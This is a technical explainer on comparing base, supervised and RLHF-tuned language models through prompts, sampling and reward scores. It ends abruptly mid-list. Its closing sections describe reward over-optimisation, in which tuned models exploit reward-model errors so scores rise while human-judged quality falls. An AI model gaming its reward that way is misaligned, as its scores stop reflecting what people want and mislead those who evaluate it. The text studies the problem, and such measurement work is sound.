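# Comparing base, supervised and RLHF-tuned language models with reward scores and human judgement

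## The three models and what each comparison can show

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Most models in public use have gone through several rounds of training, and researchers compare the model before and after a round to find out what that round achieved.

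Most such comparisons involve three versions of a language model. The base model has had only pretraining. The supervised model is the base model after further training on example answers. The RLHF-tuned model is the supervised model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards it for the kinds of answers people prefer. The choice of which two models to compare determines which part of the training the result is about.

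### From base model to RLHF-tuned model

In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and has not been trained to stop and answer a request. Lambert (2026) shows this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and scraps of what looks like web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later rounds of training, replies to the same words in two sentences and stops.

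Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pretraining but different data. The developers collect prompts paired with good answers and adjust the model to make each answer more probable given its prompt. This teaches the model the format of question and answer. The model also learns to imitate all the examples, including any bad ones, because the training raises the probability of every answer in the set.

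The developers next train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score instead of text. People look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then take a copy of the supervised model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it until the preferred answers tend to get the higher scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores gives the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other.

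Reinforcement learning then starts from the supervised model. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole of it, and an algorithm, in the classic recipe proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is only part of what the training maximises. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the full reward as

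R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π_RL(y | x) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and π_SFT(y | x) is its probability under the supervised model. If the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. If the answer is a hundred times more likely under the model in training than under the supervised model, the logarithm is about 4.6. The developers choose β, the penalty for each unit of drift as measured by this logarithm. At β = 0.05, the value in the study's main runs, the penalty lowers that answer's score by about 0.23.

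The average of the logarithm over answers written by the model being trained is the KL divergence, which measures how far one model's distribution over texts has moved from another's. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. With one of the study's earlier reward models, lowering the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the divergence from 3.8 to 19.0. Training too far against the reward model leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while human preference falls.

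Current pipelines often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, or run several reinforcement learning stages, some of which reward answers that pass an automatic check. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus 1.5, an open model family, in July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). It has a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for each stage. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists base, SFT, RL, DPO and final versions of the 8-billion-parameter model.

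### The standard example: summaries of Reddit posts

The study by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI is still the usual historical reference for a three-way comparison. Researchers continue to use its set-up. For example, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

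The task was to summarise Reddit posts, to which users often add a short "TL;DR". The researchers kept 123,169 posts with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and held out about 5% for validation. They trained supervised models on these summaries, collected human comparisons, trained reward models and then used reinforcement learning to tune two models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They also included base models in the comparison, with example posts and good summaries in the prompt.

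For the main test, paid labellers read a Reddit post and two summaries, one from a model and one by the post's author, and picked the better one. They preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summary in 61% of comparisons, and that of a supervised model ten times its size in 43%. Parity with the Reddit users would be 50%, so only the feedback model did better than they did. These figures don't include direct comparisons between the two models.

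The feedback model is smaller than the supervised model, so size cannot explain its lead. Feedback training also did better at equal size. When labellers graded summaries on a seven-point scale, they gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of those from the 6.7B feedback model, 20% of those from the 6.7B supervised model and 23% of the reference summaries. Part of the advantage came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries and the labellers preferred longer ones.

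### What each contrast isolates

Three models give three possible pairs.

- **Supervised v base** isolates supervised fine-tuning. Much of what it picks up is format, because a base model may know the answer and still fail to give it in a usable form.
- **RLHF-tuned v supervised** isolates everything that came after supervised fine-tuning: the human comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning, taken together. This is the pair to use for the question of what RLHF added. The supervised model is both where that training started and the reference in the penalty term.
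- **RLHF-tuned v base** covers the whole of the training after pretraining. It suits someone deciding whether all that work paid off, and it cannot assign the credit to one step.

In an invented example, the average reward score on a fixed set of prompts is −2.0 for the base model, 0 for the supervised model and 0.5 for the RLHF-tuned model. The RLHF-tuned model beats the base model by 2.5 points, but 2.0 of those points were gained before any reinforcement learning. Even if reinforcement learning had made the answers slightly worse, comparing the RLHF-tuned model with the base model would still have shown a large gain. Differences in average score can be added in this way, but win rates (the share of prompts on which one model's answer is preferred to another's) cannot, so a tester who uses human preferences has to compare each pair of models directly or compare them all with a common reference,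 as Stiennon and colleagues did.

These comparisons work only if the models share a lineage. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that outsiders can reach closed models only through the developer's interface and have no base version to test, so they cannot separate the effect of post-training from the effects of the particular model. The study therefore runs its main tests on three open model families and records the exact revision of every checkpoint.

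Comparisons within open model families also need care. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, uses 21 checkpoints, with one base, one supervised and one "aligned" model from each of seven lineages. Four of the aligned models are DPO releases, and the other three had some form of reinforcement learning, which for DeepSeekMath-7B meant training on mathematics, so an average over all seven combines different treatments. In the SmolLM2 lineage, the supervised model's listed parent is a long-context model rather than the base model tested, so comparing supervised with base includes an extra training step. Similarly, the Apertus 1.5 8B DPO checkpoint was trained from the RL checkpoint, so comparing it with the supervised model would measure two stages at once.

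Some model families include a version that skips a training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a variant of OLMo 3 7B whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no supervised stage. Such a checkpoint helps to show whether reinforcement learning has the same effect without supervised training first, which cannot be tested with the standard three models alone.

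### Why a win over the supervised model does not prove that reinforcement learning was needed

The comparison between the RLHF-tuned and supervised models is the easiest to over-interpret. A win for the RLHF-tuned model shows that the tuning process as a whole improved the answers. That process also included more data, more human labelling and more training, and any of these might have helped if the developers had used them differently.

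The feedback models in the Reddit study received a large amount of extra training. The supervised models made a single pass over the filtered posts, using summaries that Reddit users had written without pay. The feedback models had that same training, followed by training that used nearly 65,000 human comparisons. Those comparisons took thousands of hours from labellers whom the researchers had trained and monitored. Reinforcement learning ran for a million episodes, and in each one the model wrote a summary and received a score. The posts came from a larger pool of 287,790, since this stage needs no reference summary. For the 6.7B model, this stage took about 320 GPU-days. The supervised and feedback models also differed in numerical precision, an oversight that the researchers reported and judged to have less effect than a 20% increase in model size.

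The 43% also calls for caution because the supervised model had learned to imitate Reddit users' summaries, and the labellers then compared its summaries with others from the same source. A perfect imitator would score about 50%. Training on better summaries written by the same trained labellers would probably have raised that score, though by how much is unknown.

A fair baseline would have been a supervised model trained on demonstrations that took as much labeller time to collect as the comparisons did. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* has no such baseline. In an appendix, the researchers accept that a fair comparison would have required one but call it "prohibitively expensive". OpenAI also cites cost in its own summary of the work. The study therefore shows that RLHF, as the team carried it out, produced much better summaries than supervised training on the available data,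 but not whether spending the same labeller time on demonstrations would have worked as well.

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) gives the closest later answer. It split fixed budgets of between 100 and 20,000 training examples in different proportions between demonstrations and preference pairs, on four tasks that included the same kind of Reddit summary. Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, mixtures with more preference data worked better. On summarisation, 5,000 examples with a quarter demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. Leaving out demonstrations altogether hurt performance, most of all in mathematics.

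That is decent evidence that preference data is worth its cost after some supervised training. It is weaker evidence about RLHF as Stiennon and colleagues practised it, because Raghavendra and colleagues used DPO, which has no reward model, on models under 10 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o judge the summaries instead of people. For their main results, they also assumed that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same, but preference data kept its advantage under most of the other price ratios they tested.

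Results from Apertus 1.5 show that different training methods can produce about the same gain. Xu and colleagues applied different stages to one supervised checkpoint of the 8B model, which scored 80.2 on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks raised the score to 85.8. Online DPO, in which the model writes fresh answers during training and another model judges them, raised it to 86.1 without a reinforcement learning stage. Ordinary DPO on a fixed set of answers left it almost unchanged at 80.0, and the two successful stages in sequence raised it to 89.6. Comparing only the supervised and RL checkpoints would show the 5.6-point gain from reinforcement learning, but not that another method could match it. Training on the model's own fresh answers seems to have mattered more than the choice between the two methods, at least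 on this benchmark.

Anyone who has the reward model can also use best-of-N sampling as a control, which needs no further training. The supervised model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the tester keeps the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues used it as a mild form of optimisation. If best-of-N answers win as often as those of the RLHF-tuned model, then the human comparisons and the reward model account for the improvement, and the main benefit of reinforcement learning is avoiding the need to generate N answers for each prompt.

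### The measures

After choosing which two models to compare, a tester can use several measures, which are not interchangeable. A reward score is a model's prediction of how highly people would rate an answer, and it is weaker evidence when it comes from the reward model used in training than when it comes from a held-out one. Human side-by-side choices show which of two answers people prefer. Agreement with a stated preference shows whether an answer does what someone asked for in advance, such as being brief, whether or not readers like the result. Length-controlled results estimate how much of a preference would remain if the answers were equally long. Perplexity under the base model, the exponential of the average surprise per token, measures how predictable a text is to that model, though people often mistake it for a measure of how natural the text sounds. KL divergence from the supervised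 model measures how far tuning has moved the model, but not whether the change was an improvement.

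## Giving the three models a fair test: prompts, stopping and sampling

A comparison of the three models is fair if the differences between their answers come from training, not from how the tester worded the request, cut off the answers or sampled them. The tester can give every model exactly the same text, or give every model the same task in the format that works for it. In the second case, a tuned model gets its chat template, the markers that its developers placed around each message during training. A base model gets a text whose natural continuation is an answer, often with a few worked examples in front.

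Researchers either give every model the same prompts or adapt the prompts to each model, and neither approach is neutral. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gives base models the same prompts as their RL-trained counterparts to keep the comparison fair. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) used the same human-and-assistant format for every prompt, including those for an untuned LLaMA-7B, and compared average reward scores. In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) gave the tuned models their own templates and tested the base models both with and without examples.

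### What a bare request does to a base model

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Reddit summary experiment with open models and printed several answers to the same post. The person who wrote the post has a girlfriend of five years and has fallen for a friend. The supervised model summarises this in one sentence and stops. The base model copies the post's title, writes "A:" as if a forum reply were starting, and then keeps returning to the idea of a relationship with the wrong person until it reaches the token limit mid-sentence. A reward model gave the base answer −6.72, the supervised answer −3.42 and the PPO answer 2.87.

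Some of that gap may come from answers that lack the end-of-text token, which marks the end of an answer. The reward model gives its score at this token, the only position where training corrects the score. Huang and colleagues found that the numbers at other positions were almost always negative. When an answer lacks the token, the code uses the number at the answer's last token, even though that number means little.

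Ponce and Etchegoyhen counted how often this sort of failure happens. They treated an answer as endless if it filled the 2,048-token limit, and they also counted unrequested computer code. The table gives both rates for English requests, with endless answers first.

| Model | Base, no examples | Base, three examples | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% / 0.5% | 1.9% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.5% |
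| EuroLLM 9B | 2.0% / 0.2% | 1.3% / 0.1% | 3.8% / 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.75% / 19.0% | 13.4% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.5% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 13.5% / 23.5% | 5.5% / 0.1% | 2.1% / 0.5% |

The larger base models rarely failed in these ways, so format failures can't explain much of their deficit in English. Format failures matter a lot for the small models. Adding examples to the prompt removed nearly all the stray code but made endless answers almost three times as common in Llama 3.2 1B.

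A base model can also fail a test while producing sensible text. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing base models for reasoning, describes a base model that continues a multiple-choice question with the wrong letter and then explains why that letter is wrong, as a textbook might. A program that checks only the letter marks this as an error. The scoring assumes the model was trying to answer correctly, but its training rewarded only plausible continuation.

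The choice of prompt template can affect scores more than the differences being tested. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's own mathematics template, 23.8% with four worked examples and 0.0% with the template used for DeepSeek-R1. A tester who tried only the DeepSeek template would wrongly attribute all later improvement to tuning.

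It's odd for a base model to do best with a bare question. Liu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining included questions joined to their answers, which would make it partly a supervised model already. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the instruction-following ability of Qwen2.5 base models to synthetic data in pretraining. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by contrast, answered bare questions least often of the models Liu and colleagues tried. A model labelled "base" may therefore already behave partly like a supervised one. A tester can check by sending it some bare questions and counting how many it answers rather than continues.

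Weak baselines have already produced misleading results. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues rechecked seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with better reasoning. They did not find the improvements, because the papers had greatly understated the untuned models' scores.

### What examples in the prompt add

The usual way to help a base model follow instructions is to put examples in its prompt. The best-known prompt of this kind, URIAL, contains a set of rules and three example answers. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested it on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. On the first turn, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with them. The official tuned version scored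 8.06.

The choice of examples affects the score. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the three answers so that each followed the wrong question, the score fell to 5.04, below the score with no examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, adding a well-chosen fourth example raised the score from 6.95 to 7.61. But they found that example by trying 100 candidates on the benchmark itself, so a tester who copies the method should use separate prompts to choose the examples. Adding more examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30.

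A base model also learns only what the examples in its prompt show. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, and with them the base Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.31 on the second turn, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. Extending the same examples to two turns raised the base model's score to 6.44.

Examples in a prompt give the model information, which makes a fair test difficult. One of URIAL's three examples concerns safety. When Ponce and Etchegoyhen had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 5, the URIAL prompt raised the safety rating of the Llama 3.1 8B base model from 1.95 to 4.79, close to the tuned model's 4.93. Its average rating for general quality rose much less, from 3.45 to 3.85, against 4.62 for the tuned model. The tuned model received no examples. The base model's score with examples therefore measures how well it can answer when the person prompting it already knows what a good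 answer looks like.

The choice of examples in the prompt can decide which model wins. With URIAL, base Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 6.67 on MT-Bench and its tuned version scored 6.85. With the restyled examples from *RIDE* (2025), the same base model beat the same tuned version on all three of the study's datasets. The two results don't contradict each other because the tests differ, but a base model with different sets of examples shouldn't be treated as a single baseline.

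### A hard case: the Reddit models on news articles

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* also tested its Reddit-trained models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The 6.7B base model scored 4.60, the supervised model 4.41 and the feedback model 5.25.

Because the models had different inputs, training alone may not explain why the supervised model, trained on Reddit posts, did worse on news than the base model, and the feedback model did better than both. The base model's prompt held up to 1,999 tokens, and the researchers filled the space before the article with as many news articles and good summaries as would fit. The supervised and feedback models got the article followed by "TL;DR:", with no examples and a limit of 512 tokens. If an article was too long, the researchers' code cut it at a line break.

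So the base model had seen what a news summary should look like, while the supervised model had seen only Reddit. The base model may also have seen more of each article, but that probably mattered less, since labellers gave an average of 6.23 to the article's first three sentences, copied word for word. Copying was therefore no handicap on this task, which may also help explain why the base model did well, since about 76% of the word pairs in its summaries matched the article, compared with 57% for the supervised model.

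The base model's lead of 0.19 therefore can't show that supervised training did harm. The lead also reversed at 1.3B, where the supervised model scored 4.26 and the base model 4.11. The comparison between the feedback and supervised models is much fairer because both had the same format and limit, and the gap between them was 0.84. The feedback model also beat the base model without being given examples, so the unequal inputs make that win more convincing.

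A further run that gave all three models the same examples would have helped to separate the effect of the examples from that of training. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) made a similar check in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, using 120 pairs of base and tuned models to predict people's choices in bargaining and other repeated games. When each model used its own format, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio fell to 5.0 to 1 when both models received identical plain text, and to 5.3 to 1 when both used the tuned model's chat template.

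The base models won in every comparison, so format can't explain why they won, but their advantage nearly halved once the inputs matched. Reporting both versions lets readers see this. If the winner changes with the format, the tester should say so. Shapira and colleagues also avoided stopping and sampling problems by reading off the probabilities of the possible decisions instead of generating text. That works for a choice between "accept" and "reject" but not for a summary.

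### Choosing prompts and templates

The prompts should come from the use the tester cares about, and none of the models should have trained on them. Stiennon and colleagues removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates from their Reddit data, which could have put the same post in both the training and test sets. They also set aside 1,913 validation posts for choosing between models during development and left these out of the final evaluation. About two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, so their main result is largely about summarising that kind of post. Mukobi and colleagues drew their training prompts evenly from five datasets, which included ordinary web questions and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The average score on such a mixture depends on the proportions, so it helps to report each source separately.

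Some researchers leave out chat templates, even for tuned models. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that adding the template, with the wording of the prompt unchanged, lowered accuracy on 200 mathematics questions for all six models tested. *LLM DNA* (2025), which traces which models descend from which, calls comparison without templates fairer because leaving them out made its family detection 1 to 3% more accurate. This recommendation is doubtful for a test of tuning. If removing the template makes a tuned model easier to match with its relatives, it may also hide part of what the tuning changed. The template is also on when people use a chat model.

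Templates can differ within a model family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained models of four sizes as sellers, and the templates for the larger two added an empty reasoning section before each reply. The study used each model's published template both before and after reinforcement learning, so this difference could not affect the comparison within each size. It also checked every prompt by converting it to tokens and back, and confirmed that no template markers appeared in the text that buyers saw.

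### Stopping and cutting

The three models differ in how they were trained to stop. The supervised model was trained on example answers that each ended with an end-of-text token. The RLHF-tuned model may also have been penalised for failing to produce one. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training code gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that had not ended within 48 tokens. A base model has not been trained in either way to end its answers to requests, so a shared token limit will cut it off most often.

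If the prompt contains examples, the tester can put a separator between them, such as the row of equals signs that Stiennon and colleagues used, and cut the base model's output where the separator appears again. Without examples, the tester can either score the cut-off text as it is or trim it to the last full sentence. Trimming makes the base model look better because readers no longer see that it failed to stop. In either case, the tester should report the share of answers that reached the length limit alongside the main result.

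A supervised model that never stops generating text may have been trained with a bug. Many training scripts pad short examples with the end-of-text token and then exclude padding from the loss. As Huang and colleagues point out, this also excludes the real end-of-text tokens, so the model doesn't learn to stop. If the RLHF model does stop, reinforcement learning would appear to have fixed a weakness in supervised fine-tuning, when the cause was a one-line coding error.

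How much text a token limit allows also depends on the tokeniser. Reddit summaries that had at most 48 tokens in the original study had up to 53 in the reproduction. This rarely matters when comparing models from one lineage, but the limit should be in words or characters if the comparison includes any outside model.

### Temperature and repeated samples

Temperature controls how far a model strays from its most probable token. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i, the chance of picking that token at temperature T is

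p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At temperature T = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures give more weight to the most likely tokens, and at T = 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

Changing the sampling temperature affects base models more than tuned ones. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) explain why in *LLM Probability Concentration* using the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Tuning cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. With so few plausible tokens left, the sampling method has little effect on the output. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in MT-Bench scores, which changed a good deal with temperature for the base model but hardly at all for the tuned one. A high temperature can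 therefore widen the gap in scores between the two models without any change in their training.

Stiennon and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0, after a sweep found that very low temperatures worked best for the task. The choice of temperature could still change how the models ranked. On ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, the feedback models scored slightly below the supervised models at temperature 0 but above them at higher temperatures.

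The alternative is to tune the temperature for each model. *GSLM2* (2026), a study of speech models, chose temperatures aimed at the same amount of repetition from every model, then repeated the test at a fixed temperature of 1.0. An AI judge gave the GSLM2 model with 60,000 hours of speech data a score of 3.05 at its tuned temperature of 1.59 and 3.60 at 1.0. The study concludes that model rankings depend on the temperature. For a comparison of training stages, a fixed temperature gives the simpler main result. If the tester also tunes the temperature, each model should get the same number of tries, on prompts outside the test set. The same applies to a repetition penalty, which lowers the chance of tokens the model has already used. Ponce and Etchegoyhen applied one only to the base models, which is reasonable when each model gets a prompt format suited to it but breaks the rule of identical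 settings.

Above T = 0, one answer per prompt is partly luck. If the tester compares two models on n prompts with k answers each and averages the difference in score, the standard error is

√[ (s_p² + s_a² / k) / n ]

where s_p is how much the true difference varies between prompts and s_a is how much it varies between repeated answers to one prompt. Suppose both are 1 point. With 400 prompts and one answer each, the error is 0.071. Five answers per prompt bring it down to 0.055, but spending the same effort on 2,000 different prompts brings it down to 0.032. New prompts are the better buy if they are available.

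Repeated answers from a tuned model can also be near copies. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-14B-Instruct at T = 1. For 28.5% of the questions, all ten fell into a single group of similarly worded answers, and none of the other sampling settings it tried lowered that share. The tester should average over the repeats and never keep only the best, because keeping the best would turn the test into best-of-N sampling and favour the model with the most varied output.

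### Removing what gives a model away

Judges should not be able to recognise a model by traces unrelated to quality, such as end markers, template tags or a stray "A:" at the start, because that would undo any blinding. On the news articles, differences in tokenisation affected capitals and punctuation, so Stiennon and colleagues put every output into lower case and restored the capitals with one set of rules. They then checked that reference summaries tokenised in different ways came out identical. Headings, lists and bold type should stay, because a user would see them as part of the answer and removing them would change what the test measures.

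### A specification to fix in advance

For the Reddit task, a tester could write down the following before generating any answers. The numbers are illustrative.

- **Prompts:** 1,000 posts from the intended use, with no duplicates and none from training, development or the choice of examples.
- **Run A, identical input:** the post followed by "TL;DR:", as plain text for all three models.
- **Run B, suited formats:** chat templates for the tuned models, if they have them, and three fixed examples for the base model.
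- **Run C, control:** the same three examples for all three models.
- **Context:** 2,000 tokens for every model, with long posts cut at a paragraph break. Any request for a particular length is the same for all.
- **Stopping:** the end-of-text token, the separator or 100 tokens, whichever comes first. Cut-off answers stay in the test as they are, and empty ones count as losses.
- **Sampling:** T = 0 with one answer for the main result, then T = 0.7 with three answers, averaged. No repetition penalty except for the base model in run B.
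- **Clean-up:** one script for all outputs, which removes markers and tags and leaves the wording and layout alone.
- **Deciding result:** RLHF-tuned against supervised in run B, with the other runs reported beside it whatever they show.

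## What a reward score measures and when it misleads

The easiest way to compare the three models is to run a reward model over their answers and average the scores, which takes minutes and needs no labellers. But the average is only a prediction of human preference, and it is least reliable for the RLHF-tuned model, because that model was trained to raise that score.

### From two scores to a probability

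Take two answers to the same prompt, A and B, with scores r_A and r_B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 0.5 gives 62%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In training, the reward model pays a loss for each human comparison, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice:

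loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_chosen)))

Now add to every score a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt x. The difference inside the loss becomes

[r(x, y_rejected) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_chosen) + c(x)] = r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_chosen)

so the loss stays the same whatever c(x) is. Training therefore does nothing to fix the general level of the scores on a prompt. A reward model could give every summary of a post about dating 3 points more than every summary of a post about tax, and its loss would be no worse. Only differences between answers to the same prompt carry meaning.

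Developers often choose a zero point after training the reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged 0. This makes charts easier to read, but it fixes only the average over a whole set of prompts. Testers should still subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt, and should never compare two models' averages from different sets of posts.

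The size of a point also varies between reward models, so a lead of 1.2 points on one may be smaller than a lead of 0.5 on another. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and related systems and avoided comparing score margins across them because each has its own scale. They used margins only within a model and compared models by how often each ranked the right answer first.

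Even a well-scaled score can only predict the choices of people like those who labelled the training data, and those people often disagree. On news summaries, the 6.7B reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

### Mean difference and share of prompts won

Different summaries of the same paired scores can favour different models. Suppose the tuned model scores 0.2 points below the supervised model on nine prompts and 5 points above it on a tenth. The mean difference is (9 × −0.2 + 5) / 10 = +0.32, which favours the tuned model, but the tuned model's win rate is only 10%.

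Putting each difference through the Bradley-Terry formula before averaging gives a third answer. Each of the nine deficits of 0.2 becomes a 45% chance of winning, and the one lead of 5 becomes a 99% chance, so the average is about 50%. By this measure the models are about even, because the one clear win offsets nine near-ties that lean slightly the other way.

The averaged probability is the best estimate of a human win rate if the reward model's scale is right, and the mean difference is the most sensitive to a few extreme scores. The share of prompts won ignores the size of each lead, so it doesn't depend on the scale. It makes sense to report the mean difference and the share together. When they favor different models, someone should read the answers with the largest differences, since a 5-point lead sometimes reflects a brilliant answer and sometimes a flaw in the reward model.

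### Why a higher score is weak evidence for the tuned model

The main objection to using reward scores in this comparison runs as follows.

1. A reward model's score reflects what people like about an answer, plus some error.
2. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for the high score.
3. Some answers score highly because of the error.
4. So the average score will rise if training finds better answers, and it will also rise if training finds answers that exploit the error.

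A higher score from the training reward model shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the answers improved. The tester learns more if the tuned model fails to beat the supervised model even on the score it was trained to raise, because that means something went wrong in the training.

The harm from errors in a reward score depends on the kind of error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the mildest case, in which the error is random noise independent of quality, and both are normally distributed. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be 1 point above average in quality. The score exaggerates the improvement, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

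A tester could work with scores that had only this kind of noise, but such noise cannot explain why optimisation past some point lowers quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of this decline to answers that differ from those in the reward model's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when answers are too long for readers.

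### The evidence for over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues tested this with human judges. They tuned a series of models against an earlier version of their reward model, varying β, the penalty for drifting from the supervised model. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with those written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, human preference diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. One of these models reached a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model, compared with 19.0 for the model tuned against the same reward model at β = 0.05.

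Measuring the whole curve with human labellers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to choose the better answer in each pair. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score as the model moved away from its starting point.

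The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

- best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. Since KL is the square of d, the entire gain is gone at four times the KL at the peak. The researchers chose the curve's formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

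Bigger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Using four times as many different comparisons helped a good deal, but going over the same ones four times made no difference. In these runs, the KL penalty worked much like stopping early, in that it did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

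Using a gold model as the labeller is a weakness in the design because it leaves out any gap between human labels and what people actually want. The curves show only how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so over-optimisation against real human labels could be worse than they suggest.

Later work extended the result to models trained directly on preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO when the win rate judged by GPT-4 replaces the gold score. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

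Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much more data helps. They used a 70B gold model, trained proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. The best gold gain a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both curves flatten early. The trend also held with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's true ranking.

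Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how far to optimise. The useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so adding labels raises it only slightly. Exceeding it risks over-optimisation.

A tester with only one checkpoint can't tell from a high training score whether quality has already passed its peak. If the developers saved several checkpoints during reinforcement learning, the tester can score them all with a second reward model, or show people a sample of outputs from each, to check whether quality was still rising when training stopped.

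### What a held-out reward model adds

The usual reply to the objection is to score the answers with a held-out reward model, one that wasn't used in training. The tuned model then gains nothing from exploiting errors that only the training reward model makes, though it can still benefit from errors that both reward models make.

An invented example shows how an error shared by two reward models can inflate a held-out score. Let the training score be q + s + e, where q is quality, s is the shared error and e is an error specific to the training reward model. The held-out score is q + s + f, where f is the held-out model's own error. Suppose all four parts are independent and equally variable. If selection raises the training score by 3 points, then q, s and e each rise by 1 on average. The held-out score rises by 2, but only half of that gain is an improvement in quality, because the other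 half comes from the shared error.

Reward models do share errors. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the leader on a major benchmark. Three came from one training pipeline, which makes their agreement less surprising, but the other two had different developers. All five had these biases:

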